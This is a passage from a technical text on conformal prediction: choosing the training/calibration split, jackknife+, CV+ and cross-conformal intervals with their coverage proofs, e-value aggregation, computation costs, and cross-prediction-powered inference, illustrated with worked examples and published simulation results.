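3.29 + 1.645 × d/(n₁ − d − 1) + 3.5/n₂,

plus the effect of rounding. That effect can be larger than the third term, but it vanishes for calibration sets of 99, 199 or 299, where (n₂ + 1) × 0.9 is a whole number.

Limited training data and limited calibration data each lengthen the interval by an amount proportional to one over the size of that set, so Das and colleagues conclude that the shortest average interval for least squares needs training and calibration sets of the same order. This means that neither share should shrink towards zero as n grows, but the two need not be equal. The extra length from training is also proportional to d, so the best ratio of training to calibration data grows roughly with the square root of d. In the running example, the interval is shortest with about 180 calibration cases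 for 50 features and about 90 for 200. Das and colleagues used 5 features in their simulations, for which the formula puts the best calibration share near 40 percent. This fits their finding that roughly equal sets did best at every sample size from 100 to 2,000.

Flexible learners improve more slowly with more data, so they need a larger training share. Kernel regression predicts by averaging the outcomes of nearby training cases. With n₁ training cases and d features, its excess error shrinks like n₁^(−4/(4+d)). Das and colleagues set this equal to 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of calibration cases, and get n₁ of order n₂^(1+d/4). With 5 features the exponent is 9/4, so the calibration share should fall towards zero as the dataset grows. For neural networks, they use a known upper bound on the error in place of its exact rate, and the exponent depends on how smooth the true relationship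 is.

The published exponents come from setting the two errors equal, which generally gives a different split from minimising their sum. If the excess error shrinks like n₁^(−β), the sum is smallest when n₁ is of order n₂^(2/(1+β)). The two rules agree for least squares, where β is 1, but for kernel regression with 5 features, minimising the sum gives an exponent of about 1.4 instead of 2.25. Training should still get most of the data, but the expansion supports a less extreme split than the published exponents imply.

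The best split also depends on what the analyst wants to minimise. Intervals can be short on average while their length varies widely between calibration sets. Das and colleagues therefore also consider the mean squared difference between the interval's length and the ideal length. Calibration contributes a variance of order 1/n₂, while for least squares the squared extra length due to training error is only of order 1/n₁². Equating the two gives n₁ of order √n₂, so most of the data should go to calibration, the reverse of the earlier advice. The shift is milder in the running example, because 1,000 observations are few for 50 or 200 features. The second criterion raises the best calibration share from 18 to about 37 percent with 50 features, and from 9 to about 15 percent with 200.

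Higher coverage levels also call for more calibration data. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, bound the expected gap between the length of a conformalized quantile regression interval and the ideal length. With n₁ training and n₂ calibration cases, the bound is of order

1/√n₁ + 1/(α²n₁) + 1/√n₂ + exp(−α²n₂).

With 500 calibration cases, the last term is negligible for α = 0.1, at about 0.007, but it is about 0.95 for α = 0.01. It becomes small only when n₂ is well above 1/α², or 10,000 for 99% coverage. This is an upper bound with unspecified constants, so far fewer calibration cases may be enough. For the running example, the expansion by Das and colleagues gives a best calibration share for 99% intervals of about 30 percent with 50 features and 17 percent with 200, nearly twice the shares for 90% intervals.

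### Estimating the split from the data

The constants in these formulas are unknown for most learners. Trying many splits on the full data would reveal the best one, but each trial requires training a model. Das and colleagues propose to find the best share on small subsets and extrapolate:

1. Divide the data into several random subsets of ℓ observations each, for instance five or ten.
2. In each subset, try training shares such as 40, 50, … 90 percent. Train, calibrate and record the length of the interval.
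3. Note the share with the shortest interval in each subset, and average these shares to get c.
4. Assume that the best split satisfies n₁ = C × n₂ᵇ at every sample size. Take the exponent b from theory, compute C from c and ℓ, and solve for the training share at the full n.

At least one of the training shares tried must leave enough calibration cases for a finite interval. For least squares, b is 1, and the best share found on the subsets applies unchanged to the full sample. For kernel regression on 2,000 simulated observations, subsets of 300 gave a best training share of about 75 percent, which extrapolates to 91 percent. For neural networks, subsets of 100 gave 60 percent, which extrapolates to 93 percent. Both extrapolated shares were close to the best share in simulations at the full sample size.

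The one real dataset contains 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, with 824 available for training and calibration. On four subsets of 206 measurements, a neural network did best when 66 percent of the data went to training. With b = 5, extrapolating to all 824 measurements gives a training share of 88 percent, which leaves about 99 for calibration. Das and colleagues report that this share agrees with the interval lengths measured on all 824.

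The extrapolation depends heavily on b, which they chose heuristically by assuming that the strength depends jointly on all eight features and is not very smooth. With b = 1 the answer would stay at 66 percent. With the exponent of about 1.7 that comes from minimising the sum of the costs, it would be 78 percent. A high training share worked well on one dataset, but that isn't enough to determine which exponent is right. The outcomes used to choose the split are also used in the final calibration, so the coverage proof no longer applies exactly, though choosing a single number from averaged results should do little harm.

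### Rules of thumb

Most analysts reserve a fixed share of the data for calibration. Das and colleagues describe splitting the data into equal halves as a common convention in research papers. Zeni and colleagues find that applied work usually reserves between 25 and 33 percent. They also cite 2014 advice from Linusson and colleagues, developed for classifiers, to reserve 15 to 30 percent and at least a few hundred cases, unless that leaves too few for training.

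In the running example, reserving 25 to 33 percent of the data for calibration gives an interval barely longer than the shortest possible with 50 features. With 200, it is 2 to 4 percent longer, compared with 13 percent for a half split. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) found that, on real data, moving from a 50/50 split to 75% training and 25% calibration shortened the intervals by 7 percent on average, with no significant change in coverage. The same change in the running example shortens them by about 2 percent with 50 features and 9 percent with 200.

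Tassopoulou and colleagues chose the calibration share by experiment, varying it from 1 to 30 percent for five kinds of model, two brain regions and three coverage levels, and measuring coverage and band width on held-out people. They settled on 20 percent, or 414 people, as a practical choice that reached the intended coverage without wide bands. With 414 people, the standard deviation of coverage at the 90% level is about 1.5 percentage points. They also report that measured coverage rose above the intended level as the calibration share grew. The proof predicts no such rise, since average coverage is at least 1 − α at any calibration size and the allowance for rounding shrinks with more cases. Chance may explain part of it, because they averaged over only ten random splits of the same people.

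The minimum of a few hundred cases is easier to justify than any percentage, because the Beta distribution of coverage depends on the number of calibration cases, not on their share of the data. With 200 cases, 90% intervals have coverage below 85% in about 1 dataset in 70. If there are 10,000 observations, 200 cases are only 2% of the data, so reserving 25% is far more than steady coverage requires. If there are 300 observations, reserving 200 leaves only 100 for training. The analyst then has to accept less certain coverage or a worse model, or use one of the cross-fitted intervals that need no reserved set.

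## Prediction intervals from cross-fitting

Cross-fitting removes the need for a separate calibration set, because all 1,000 out-of-fold misses can set the width of a prediction interval while each model trains on nearly all the data. But the misses come from many slightly different models, so it is unclear where to centre the interval. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) proposed two solutions, jackknife+ and CV+, and proved lower bounds on their coverage.

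### Five methods on six patients

Suppose six patients recover in 4, 8, 5, 11, 6 and 14 days, and the learner predicts the average of its training outcomes, which is 8 days when it trains on all six. The analyst wants a 70% prediction interval for a seventh patient, so α = 0.3 (six cases are too few for a finite 90% interval). As in split conformal prediction, the analyst rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) = 4.9 up to 5 and uses the fifth smallest of six values.

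Full conformal prediction tries every possible outcome y for the new patient. For each y, the analyst trains the model on all seven outcomes and keeps y if its miss is no larger than the fifth smallest miss among the six real patients. For y = 13, the average of the seven outcomes is 8.71, so y misses by 4.29. The fifth smallest miss among the real patients is 4.71, so 13 is kept. For y = 14, y misses by 5.14 and the fifth smallest miss is 4.86, so 14 is excluded. The values kept form the prediction interval, which runs from 3.8 to 13.6 days.

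The jackknife also uses all the data, but without trial outcomes. The analyst trains one model on all six patients and six more models that each leave out one patient. The interval is the full model's prediction, 8, plus or minus the fifth smallest leave-one-out miss, 4.8, or 3.2 to 12.8.

Jackknife+ uses the same misses but centres them on leave-one-out predictions instead of the full model's prediction. For each patient i, the analyst takes the new patient's prediction from the model trained without patient i, then subtracts and adds patient i's miss to get a range. The interval runs from the second smallest of the six lower ends to the fifth smallest of the six upper ends.

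CV+ does the same with K folds. Here the folds are (4, 8), (5, 11) and (6, 14), and each fold's model averages the other four patients.

| Days | Average of the other five | Miss | Jackknife+ range | Average of the other two folds | Miss | CV+ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 to 13.6 | 9 | 5 | 4 to 14 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 to 8.0 | 9 | 1 | 8 to 10 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 to 12.2 | 8 | 3 | 5 to 11 |
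| 11 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 to 11.0 | 8 | 3 | 5 to 11 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 to 10.8 | 7 | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| 14 | 6.8 | 7.2 | −0.4 to 14.0 | 7 | 7 | 0 to 14 |

Jackknife+ gives 3.8 to 13.6 and CV+ gives 4 to 14. Jackknife+ agrees exactly with full conformal prediction here. This is special to averages, because including both y and patient i's value in the average doesn't change which of them lies further from it.

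Vladimir Vovk's cross-conformal prediction, from 2015, uses the same ranges as CV+, but it counts how many contain each value y instead of sorting their endpoints. The prediction set includes y if (1 + that count)/(n + 1) is larger than α. With six patients and α = 0.3, at least two ranges must contain y, which again gives 4 to 14. Barber and colleagues show that the cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval. It can be smaller, and it can have gaps when the fold models disagree widely.

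### Why each miss needs its own model

The jackknife measures the errors of the leave-one-out models but centers its interval on the full model's prediction. This is fine if the two kinds of model agree, but they need not. Barber and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every outcome is 0, and the learner predicts 0 for any case it was trained on and the size of its training set for any other case. With 1,000 observations, every leave-one-out model has 999 training cases and is off by 999 on the case left out. The full model predicts 1,000 for a new case, so the jackknife interval is 1,000 ± 999, or 1 to 1,999, which never contains the true outcome. The jackknife+ uses the leave-one-out models' predictions for the new case, so its interval is 999 ± 999, or 0 to 1,998, which always contains the true outcome.

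Jackknife+ compares the prediction errors for patient i and the new patient under the same model, which was trained without either of them. Swapping the two patients would leave that model unchanged and only swap their errors, so each is equally likely to have the larger error, however erratic the learner is. The jackknife lacks this symmetry because it predicts the new patient's outcome with the full model, which was trained on patient i's data.

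For the same reason, the learner must not use the order of its training data. Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition if it draws its cases at random.

### Where the factor two comes from

Barber and colleagues proved that a jackknife+ interval has coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any learner and any distribution, provided the data are exchangeable. A nominal 90% interval therefore has a guarantee of 80%. Their proof treats the n observations and the new case as players in a tournament:

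1. Each pair plays one game. Train a model on all the other cases, without either player. The player with the larger miss under that model wins.
2. Call a player strange if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) games. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that means at least 901 of its 1,000 games.
3. Count the strange players. Each one loses at most 99 games. If there are s of them, they play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and at most one player wins each game. So s(s − 1)/2 is at most 99s, and s is at most 199.
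4. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 players, so it is strange with a probability of at most 199/1,001, or 19.9 percent.
5. The jackknife+ interval can only miss the new outcome if the new case is strange.

The factor of two comes from step 3. Only one player loses each game between two strange players, so strange players lose on average half their games against one another. The losses in a group of 199 can therefore be spread so that nobody loses more than 99 games.

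For K folds, players in the same fold do not play each other, which loosens the count a little. The coverage of CV+ is at least

1 − 2α − min{2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1), (1 − K/n)/(K + 1)}.

With 1,000 observations, a nominal 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of at least 79.2% with 5 folds, 78.2% with 10 and 76.3% with 20. The guarantee rises again as the number of folds grows further, reaching 80% for leave-one-out. Cross-conformal sets have the same guarantee.

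When K is small, a different argument gives nearly the same bound. *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) describes each fold as a separate split conformal test. The fold's p-value for y is roughly the share of its cases that the model misses by at least as much as it would miss y. Cross-conformal prediction keeps y if the average of the K p-values is above a threshold slightly higher than α. Each p-value is at most α with probability no more than α, but the average can be at most α with probability up to 2α. For example, suppose two p-values move in opposite directions whenever both are below 0.2, so that one is 0.03 when the other is 0.17. Their average is then exactly 0.1 with probability 0.2. No form of dependence can raise the probability above 2α, so twice the average is always a valid p-value.

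The jackknife-minmax uses the leave-one-out models to guarantee 1 − α coverage. For the six patients, it subtracts the fifth smallest miss from the lowest leave-one-out prediction and adds it to the highest, which gives an interval of 2.0 to 13.6. Barber and colleagues found the jackknife-minmax interval generally too wide in practice, and it always contains the jackknife+ interval.

### Why coverage is usually close to the nominal level

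When the learner is stable, leaving out two cases hardly changes the model, so each case has nearly the same miss against every opponent in the tournament. The results then rank the cases by the size of their misses. Only the top 10 percent can beat 90 percent of the others, so coverage is close to 90 percent. Coverage can fall to 80 percent only if a case's miss changes with its opponent, so that the results form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

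Barber and colleagues bound the coverage of jackknife intervals for models whose predictions change little when one observation is left out. Suppose that leaving out one observation changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most ν. The jackknife+ interval, extended by 2ε at each end, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. The plain jackknife interval, extended by ε at each end, has coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. Nearest-neighbour averages satisfy the condition with ε = 0, because leaving out a case changes the prediction only if that case is one of the neighbours. With five neighbours and n observations, ν is 5/n.

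However, the bound is loose. For five neighbours and 1,000 observations, it guarantees only 62 percent coverage for jackknife+, less than the 80 percent guaranteed for any learner. It passes 80 percent at about 8,000 observations and reaches 87 percent at 100,000. For datasets of ordinary size, the reasons to expect 90 percent are therefore the ranking argument and experiments.

Barber and colleagues also constructed a learner whose coverage falls to the bound. A little under 20 percent of cases are hard, with a true outcome of 100, and the rest are easy, with an outcome of 0 that the model always predicts correctly. Every case also has a random sign, +1 or −1, and a random number c between −1 and 1. For a hard case, the model predicts 100 × c × (the product of the signs of all its training cases).

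Leaving out a case with a negative sign flips every prediction for hard cases. In about half of the games between two hard cases, the one with the smaller c therefore has the larger miss. A new hard case beats about half of the other hard cases, whatever its own c is, and all the easy ones, which together make up about 90 percent of all players. Almost every hard case is therefore strange, so the interval misses nearly all of them and coverage approaches 80 percent as n grows. This learner has no practical use, but it proves that nobody can remove the factor two without an assumption about the learner or the data.

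### The original experiments

Barber and colleagues simulated least squares with 100 observations and between 5 and 200 normally distributed features, aiming for 90% coverage. When there were more features than observations, they used the solution with the smallest weights. This tests stability well because least squares is most erratic when the number of features is close to the number of training cases.

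With fewer than about 100 features, the jackknife and jackknife+ had almost the same width and coverage close to 90 percent. At 100 features, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50 percent, while jackknife+ kept its coverage with only slightly wider intervals. With many more features than observations, the learner became stable again and the two methods agreed. Intervals built from the training errors had zero coverage from 100 features upwards, because the model passed through every training point. With more than 100 features, the model could also pass through any trial outcome, so full conformal prediction excluded none of them. Its intervals are then infinitely long in theory, so Barber and colleagues cut them off at a finite range.

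Split conformal prediction with a half split had the right coverage throughout. Its intervals were widest near 50 features because it trained on only 50 cases, so Barber and colleagues caution against reading the location of that spike as a difference between the methods. Away from the two spikes, jackknife+ often gave shorter intervals.

They then used three real datasets: violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, comments on 52,397 blog posts, and the use of medical services by 33,005 people. From each, they drew 200 observations for training and tested on the rest, repeating this 20 times with ridge regression, random forests and neural networks. Jackknife and jackknife+ intervals had coverage very close to 90 percent. For the less stable learners, jackknife+ intervals were sometimes slightly wider than jackknife intervals and had somewhat higher coverage. Jackknife intervals were usually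 the narrowest, followed by jackknife+, ten-fold CV+ and split conformal, though split conformal intervals were sometimes about as narrow as jackknife+ intervals and sometimes much wider.

The half split in these comparisons favours cross-fitting because it leaves only 100 of the 200 observations for fitting models with around 100 to 280 features. A smaller calibration set would have narrowed the gap.

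### Lengths in the running example

For the running example, normal approximations give the following average lengths of nominal 90% intervals. A perfect model's interval would be 3.29 long.

| Method | Models trained on | Length, d = 50 | Length, d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, half for calibration | 500 | 3.48 | 4.26 |
| Split conformal, 10% for calibration | 900 | 3.43 | 3.78 |
| CV+, ten folds | 900 | 3.40 | 3.79 |
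| Jackknife+ | 999 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

With 50 features, the choice of method hardly matters. With 200, jackknife+ intervals are 14 percent shorter than those from a half split, but only about 3 percent shorter than those from a 90/10 split. Ten-fold CV+ intervals are no shorter than those from the 90/10 split, since both methods train models on 900 observations. But CV+ coverage rises to about 91 percent, because its intervals are centred on roughly the average of ten models, which predicts better than any one of them.

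Cross-fitting also makes coverage steadier from one dataset to the next. In the running example, the standard deviation of jackknife+ coverage is about 1.0 percentage points with 50 features and 1.1 with 200. To match this, split conformal prediction would need roughly 900 calibration cases with 50 features and 750 with 200. The 90/10 split has only 100, and its coverage has a standard deviation of 3 points. Jackknife+ therefore combines the short intervals of a large training set with the steady coverage of a large calibration set.

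The drawback of jackknife+ is its weaker guarantee. To guarantee 90% coverage for any learner, an analyst would have to run it at a nominal 95%. In the running example, the intervals would then be about 4.0 long with 50 features and 4.4 with 200, which is longer than those of split conformal prediction even when it uses a half split.

### Coverage for the dataset in hand

The coverage guarantees so far hold on average over datasets. Split conformal prediction also has coverage close to its nominal level for nearly every individual dataset, a property called training-conditional coverage, because its coverage follows a Beta distribution whatever the learner is. Bian and Barber (2023) found in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that CV+ has this property too, though at the 1 − 2α level, and that jackknife+ and full conformal prediction do not without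 further assumptions.

Within one fold of CV+, the model is fixed and the misses are independent, just as in a calibration set. If the fold is large, their distribution must be close to the true one. With folds of m observations, the share of new outcomes that the interval misses is at most

2α + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

in all but a share δ of datasets. For 1,000 observations, ten folds and δ = 0.05, this promises coverage of only 47 percent. With 100,000 observations, it promises 77 percent. The comparable bound for split conformal prediction with 500 calibration cases is 84.5 percent. The result for CV+ is therefore reassuring about large datasets but says little about the running example.

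Jackknife+ has no group of independent misses, because each observation helps train the models that score all the others. Bian and Barber show what can go wrong, using a learner that divides the possible feature values into 100 equally likely slices, numbered 0 to 99. To predict a case, the learner adds its slice number to those of all the training cases and keeps the last two digits of the sum. If the result is below about 10, it predicts 0. Otherwise, it predicts a number far above any plausible outcome.

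When each leave-one-out model scores the observation it left out, the sum covers the same n observations, so the result is the same for every model. In about 10 percent of datasets this result is below 10, every miss is small, and the model looks excellent. For a new case in such a dataset, the new slice number replaces that of the left-out observation, so the result differs from model to model. About 90 percent of the models then make the absurd prediction, the interval lies far above the true outcome, and coverage is close to zero. In the other 90 percent of datasets, the misses are enormous and the interval contains almost everything. Average coverage therefore looks fine, but about one analyst in ten gets, with no warning, an interval that almost never contains the true outcome. A similar learner causes the same failure in full conformal prediction.

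Bian and Barber call these learners extremely unrealistic, so they also simulated ridge regression with almost no penalty on 500 observations. They used 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 features and drew 200 datasets for each. With 500 features, where the learner is unstable, the coverage of jackknife+ and full conformal intervals varied widely and was well below 90 percent in a large fraction of the datasets. Twenty-fold CV+ was very conservative in that setting. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, all the methods had coverage near 90 percent for nearly every dataset.

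This pattern suggests that coverage depends on the learner's stability, but Bian and Barber left open whether a stability condition is enough in finite samples. They cite Steinberger and Leeb, who proved for large samples that the jackknife and cross-validation have training-conditional coverage if the learner is stable. An analyst can get a rough warning by comparing the leave-one-out models' predictions for each of a few new cases. If these predictions differ by about as much as the typical prediction error, coverage is at risk, and CV+ or a calibration set is safer.

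### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Cross-conformal sets usually have coverage near 1 − α but guarantee only about 1 − 2α, so they can be shrunk without weakening the guarantee. Gasparin and Ramdas begin with a modified version that keeps y if the average p-value is above α itself, which has a guarantee of exactly 1 − 2α. They then tighten this rule in two ways. The first relies on the p-values of equal-sized folds being exchangeable. It takes the average of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and drops y if any of these averages is α or less. The second draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and keeps y only if the average of all the p-values is above α(2 − U), a threshold between α and 2α.

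Gasparin and Ramdas tested these rules on 10,000 news articles, predicting how often readers shared each one, with ten folds and nominal coverage of 90 percent. For random forests, ordinary cross-conformal sets had 90.3 percent coverage. The running averages gave 89.4 percent, the random threshold 85.3 percent, and a combination of the two 84.7 percent. These results are about what one would expect for a stable learner, because its ten p-values nearly agree. Their average then behaves like a single p-value, and a threshold that averages 0.15 gives coverage of about 85 percent.

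The sets are smaller mainly because fewer outcomes fall inside them. Split conformal prediction at a nominal 80% has the same guarantee as these methods, needs only one model, and gave the smallest sets on the news data. The new rules did better in simulations with 100 observations and between 25 and 60 features, where half of the data was too little to train a stable model. They may suit an analyst who would accept 80% coverage but has too little data to split. Gasparin and Ramdas also point out that the random threshold can be abused, because someone could redraw U until the interval looks good.

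### Averaging e-values instead of p-values

The factor of two disappears if the analyst averages e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the new outcome is y, so a large e-value is evidence against y. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is 10 or more with a probability of at most 10 percent, by Markov's inequality. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other, because its expected value is still at most 1. Vovk (2026) notes in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* that the cross-conformal version therefore keeps the standard guarantee.

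To get an e-value from one fold, the analyst can divide the squared error for a candidate outcome y by the average squared error of the fold's cases and y together. These ratios average exactly 1 across the fold's cases and y. The true outcome is exchangeable with the fold's cases, so its ratio has an expected value of 1. The analyst averages the e-values over the K folds and drops y if the average is 10 or more. This gives at least 90% coverage for any learner and any K.

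For numerical outcomes, the guarantee makes intervals much wider. With normal errors and folds of 100 cases, y must be about 3.3 standard deviations from its prediction before its e-value reaches 10, whereas an ordinary 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side. The interval is twice as long as necessary and has about 99.9% coverage. *Set-Preserving Calibration from Conformal P-Values to E-Values* (2026) addresses this kind of inefficiency by converting conformal p-values into e-values that give the same prediction set, and applies the conversion to cross-conformal prediction.

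In his own experiments, Vovk predicted labels instead of numbers. He simulated 12,000 training labels with no features and measured how strongly each method rejected the wrong labels. With p-values, more folds always helped. With e-values, three folds were best for 10 possible labels and ten folds for 100. For two labels, even two folds used too much data for training, and the best results came from training each model on one of 20 folds and calibrating it on the other 19. Vovk concludes that no number of folds suits every problem. He suggests averaging e-values over many random splits instead, which allows any training share and gives more stable results. Averaging p-values this way would bring back the factor of two.

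### What each method costs to compute

The table shows how much computation each method needs for 1,000 observations and nominal 90% intervals. The figures for full conformal prediction are based on trying 100 values of y for each new case.

| Method | Guaranteed average coverage | Model fits | Predictions per new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Full conformal | 90% | 100 per new case | 100 |
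| Jackknife | none | 1,001 | 1 |
| Jackknife+ | 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CV+, ten folds | 78% | 10 | 10 |
| Cross-conformal, ten folds | 78% | 10 | 10 |

Full conformal prediction for 200 new cases would take 20,000 fits, and each model must also predict all 1,000 training cases. This is too much computation for most learners, but shortcuts exist for least squares, ridge regression and the Lasso. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* applies full conformal prediction and jackknife+ to fast approximations of slow engineering simulations. Each observation requires a long computer run, and setting some aside would make the approximation less accurate. The analyst solves directly for the two ends of the interval instead of trying a grid of values.

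The 1,000 fits for jackknife+ are often avoidable. The exact leave-one-out shortcut for least squares also works for kernel ridge regression and smoothing splines. For a random forest, a leave-one-out prediction for observation i uses only the trees trained without it.

Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, extend the idea to models that minimise a smooth loss plus a smooth penalty. They fit the model once and estimate the effect of removing observation i with a single Newton step, which is the correction that would be exact if the loss and the penalty were quadratic. The weights without observation i are approximately

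θ̂ + J⁻¹xᵢ × ℓ′ᵢ/(1 − xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ × ℓ″ᵢ),

where θ̂ are the full model's weights, xᵢ the features of observation i, J the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and penalty, and ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ the first and second derivatives of observation i's loss with respect to its prediction. The denominator plays the same role as 1 − hᵢ in least squares.

In simulations with 100 observations and 200 features, the approximation cut the time for jackknife+ from 0.35 to 0.04 seconds, while the average interval length changed from 4.66 to 4.67 and coverage from 88.9 to 89.0 percent. On the concrete strength data, the time fell from 1.73 to 0.07 seconds and the average length barely changed. Coverage stayed at 96.6 percent, well above the nominal 90 percent. One possible reason is that Cong and Liu trained on the first 80 percent of the rows instead of a random 80 percent, so the training and test cases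 may not have been exchangeable. Their coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α holds only for large samples, and their proof assumes normally distributed features.

They also proved that, for a class of ridge-penalised linear models with well-behaved noise, the ends of the full conformal, jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax intervals all converge to the same values as the numbers of observations and features grow together. For learners like these, the extra computation of full conformal prediction makes the intervals almost no shorter, although it still provides the stronger guarantee.

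Ten-fold CV+ is the practical choice for a learner without any shortcut. The analyst must fit ten models, keep them all, and run each one for every new case. The added storage and prediction time are negligible for a regression but can matter for a large neural network that makes millions of predictions a day.

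## Correcting an average computed from model predictions

A prediction interval describes one new case, but many studies need only the average outcome in a population. Labels can be expensive. For example, someone has to visit a plot of rainforest to confirm that it has been cleared, while satellite images of every plot cost almost nothing. Suppose the analyst has n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones, with N much larger than n, all drawn at random from the same population. A model can predict the missing labels, but its errors carry over into the average. The labelled cases can correct for these errors, as long as each case corrects only models that were not trained on it.

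### The estimate and its variance

The corrected estimate is

average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average residual on the labelled cases,

where a residual is the outcome minus the prediction. If the predictions for 10,000 unlabelled patients average 7.9 days, and the labelled patients took 0.4 days longer than predicted on average, the estimate is 8.3 days. Angelopoulos and others named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023, for models trained beforehand on other data. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator.

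Let f(x) be the prediction for a case with features x, and suppose for now that f is fixed. The average prediction has the same expected value in both groups, so it cancels, and the expected value of the estimate is exactly the average outcome. This holds for any model, however bad. The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add:

Var(f(x))/N + Var(y − f(x))/n.

The first term is small because N is large. The second is the residual variance divided by n, whereas the plain average of the labelled outcomes has variance Var(y)/n. A model that explains three quarters of the variance in the outcome therefore reduces the variance of the estimate almost as much as having four times as many labels would.

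### Why the residuals must come from unseen labels

The argument fails if the labelled cases were also used to train the model. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that fits every label exactly. Its residuals are all zero, so the correction is also zero and the estimate is just the uncorrected average prediction.

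The problem is less severe with less flexible models. In the running example, suppose the analyst fits least squares with an intercept to all 1,000 labels and also has 100,000 unlabelled cases. The training residuals are too small, so the standard error is too. The nominal 95% interval contains the true average in about 94% of datasets with 50 features and 88% with 200.

Lee and Kim measured the damage for kernel ridge regression, a flexible learner. They simulated populations of 500 cases with one feature, labelled some of the cases, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The true relationship was either a wave or a gentle slope, both with sharp bumps. The table gives the average length and coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

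| True relationship, labels | Labelled average only | Labels reused | Five-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, 50 | 2.30 (94.7%) | 0.83 (57.9%) | 1.97 (91.7%) |
| Wave, 250 | 1.03 (95.0%) | 0.74 (93.9%) | 0.80 (95.1%) |
| Slope, 50 | 0.88 (94.2%) | 0.53 (41.8%) | 1.77 (91.3%) |
| Slope, 250 | 0.40 (94.9%) | 0.33 (91.7%) | 0.42 (95.9%) |

With 50 labels on the wave, the interval from reused labels is shorter than the 0.90 that the true relationship would give, and no valid method should produce a shorter interval than that. An analyst who doesn't know the true relationship can check for the same fault by comparing the variance of the training residuals with that of out-of-fold residuals. If the training residuals have a much smaller variance, the interval is too narrow.

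### From a half split to cross-prediction

The simplest fix is a half split, in which one half of the labels trains the model and the other supplies the residuals. The formula above then applies with n/2 in place of n. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use all the labels for both purposes instead:

1. Divide the labelled cases into K folds and train K models, each without one fold.
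2. Predict every unlabelled case with all K models and average the K predictions.
3. Compute each labelled case's residual from the model trained without its fold.
4. Add the average residual to the average prediction.

Step 3 never compares a model's predictions with labels it was trained on, so the estimate is still exactly unbiased. To estimate the standard error, the analyst can divide the variance of the averaged predictions by N, divide the variance of the out-of-fold residuals by n, add the two, and take the square root of the sum. Zrnic and Candès instead refit the model on 30 random subsamples of the labels to approximate the average model and its residuals.

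Suppose the features in the running example explain a variance of 3 and noise adds 1, so the outcome variance is 4. There are 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled cases.

| Method | Labels supplying residuals | 95% half-width, d = 50 | 95% half-width, d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled average, no model | none | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Single split, 900 for training | 100 | 0.202 | 0.223 |
| Half split | 500 | 0.093 | 0.114 |
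| Best single split | 776 or 552 | 0.081 | 0.113 |
| Cross-prediction, ten folds | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Moving from a half split to cross-prediction narrows the interval by 30 percent with 50 features and by 37 percent with 200. As with cross-validation, most of the gain comes from testing on twice as many cases, and the rest comes from better models.

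Training on most of the labels works badly here because the residuals on the remaining labels determine the width. The best training set for a single split minimises R(m)/(n − m) and has about √(dn) cases, which is 224 with 50 features and 448 with 200. The standard error is then about 1/(√n − √d). A half split is therefore close to the best with 200 features but trains on too many labels with 50.

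A half split uses half as many labelled cases as the plain average, so it gives a narrower interval only if the model's error is less than half the outcome's variance. In the example, the error must be below 2, and with 200 features it is 1.669.

The folds in cross-prediction share training data, but this adds almost nothing to the variance in the running example. A model's weight errors affect a fold's average residual only through that fold's average features, which are as likely to be above zero as below, so the resulting errors in different folds are practically uncorrelated.

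### Rainforest, incomes and galaxies

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three real datasets with known labels, hiding most of the labels in each trial. They estimated the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, a coefficient relating income to age and sex in a Californian survey, and the share of galaxies with spiral arms. They aimed for 90% coverage and ran 100 trials for each setting. The single split used 10 to 20 percent of the labels for training.

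All three methods had coverage close to 90 percent, although 100 trials can measure coverage only to within about 3 points. Cross-prediction gave the narrowest intervals on average in every dataset. In the income data, the single split was worse than ignoring the unlabelled cases, because the model did not predict well enough to make up for the labels used to train it.

Its intervals also varied less from trial to trial. The table shows the standard deviation of the interval's upper end at the smallest number of labels tried.

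| Data | Labels | Labelled average or regression only | Single split | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 319 | 0.0232 | 0.0240 | 0.0182 |
| Income survey | about 37,800 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Galaxies | 10,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 | 0.0029 |

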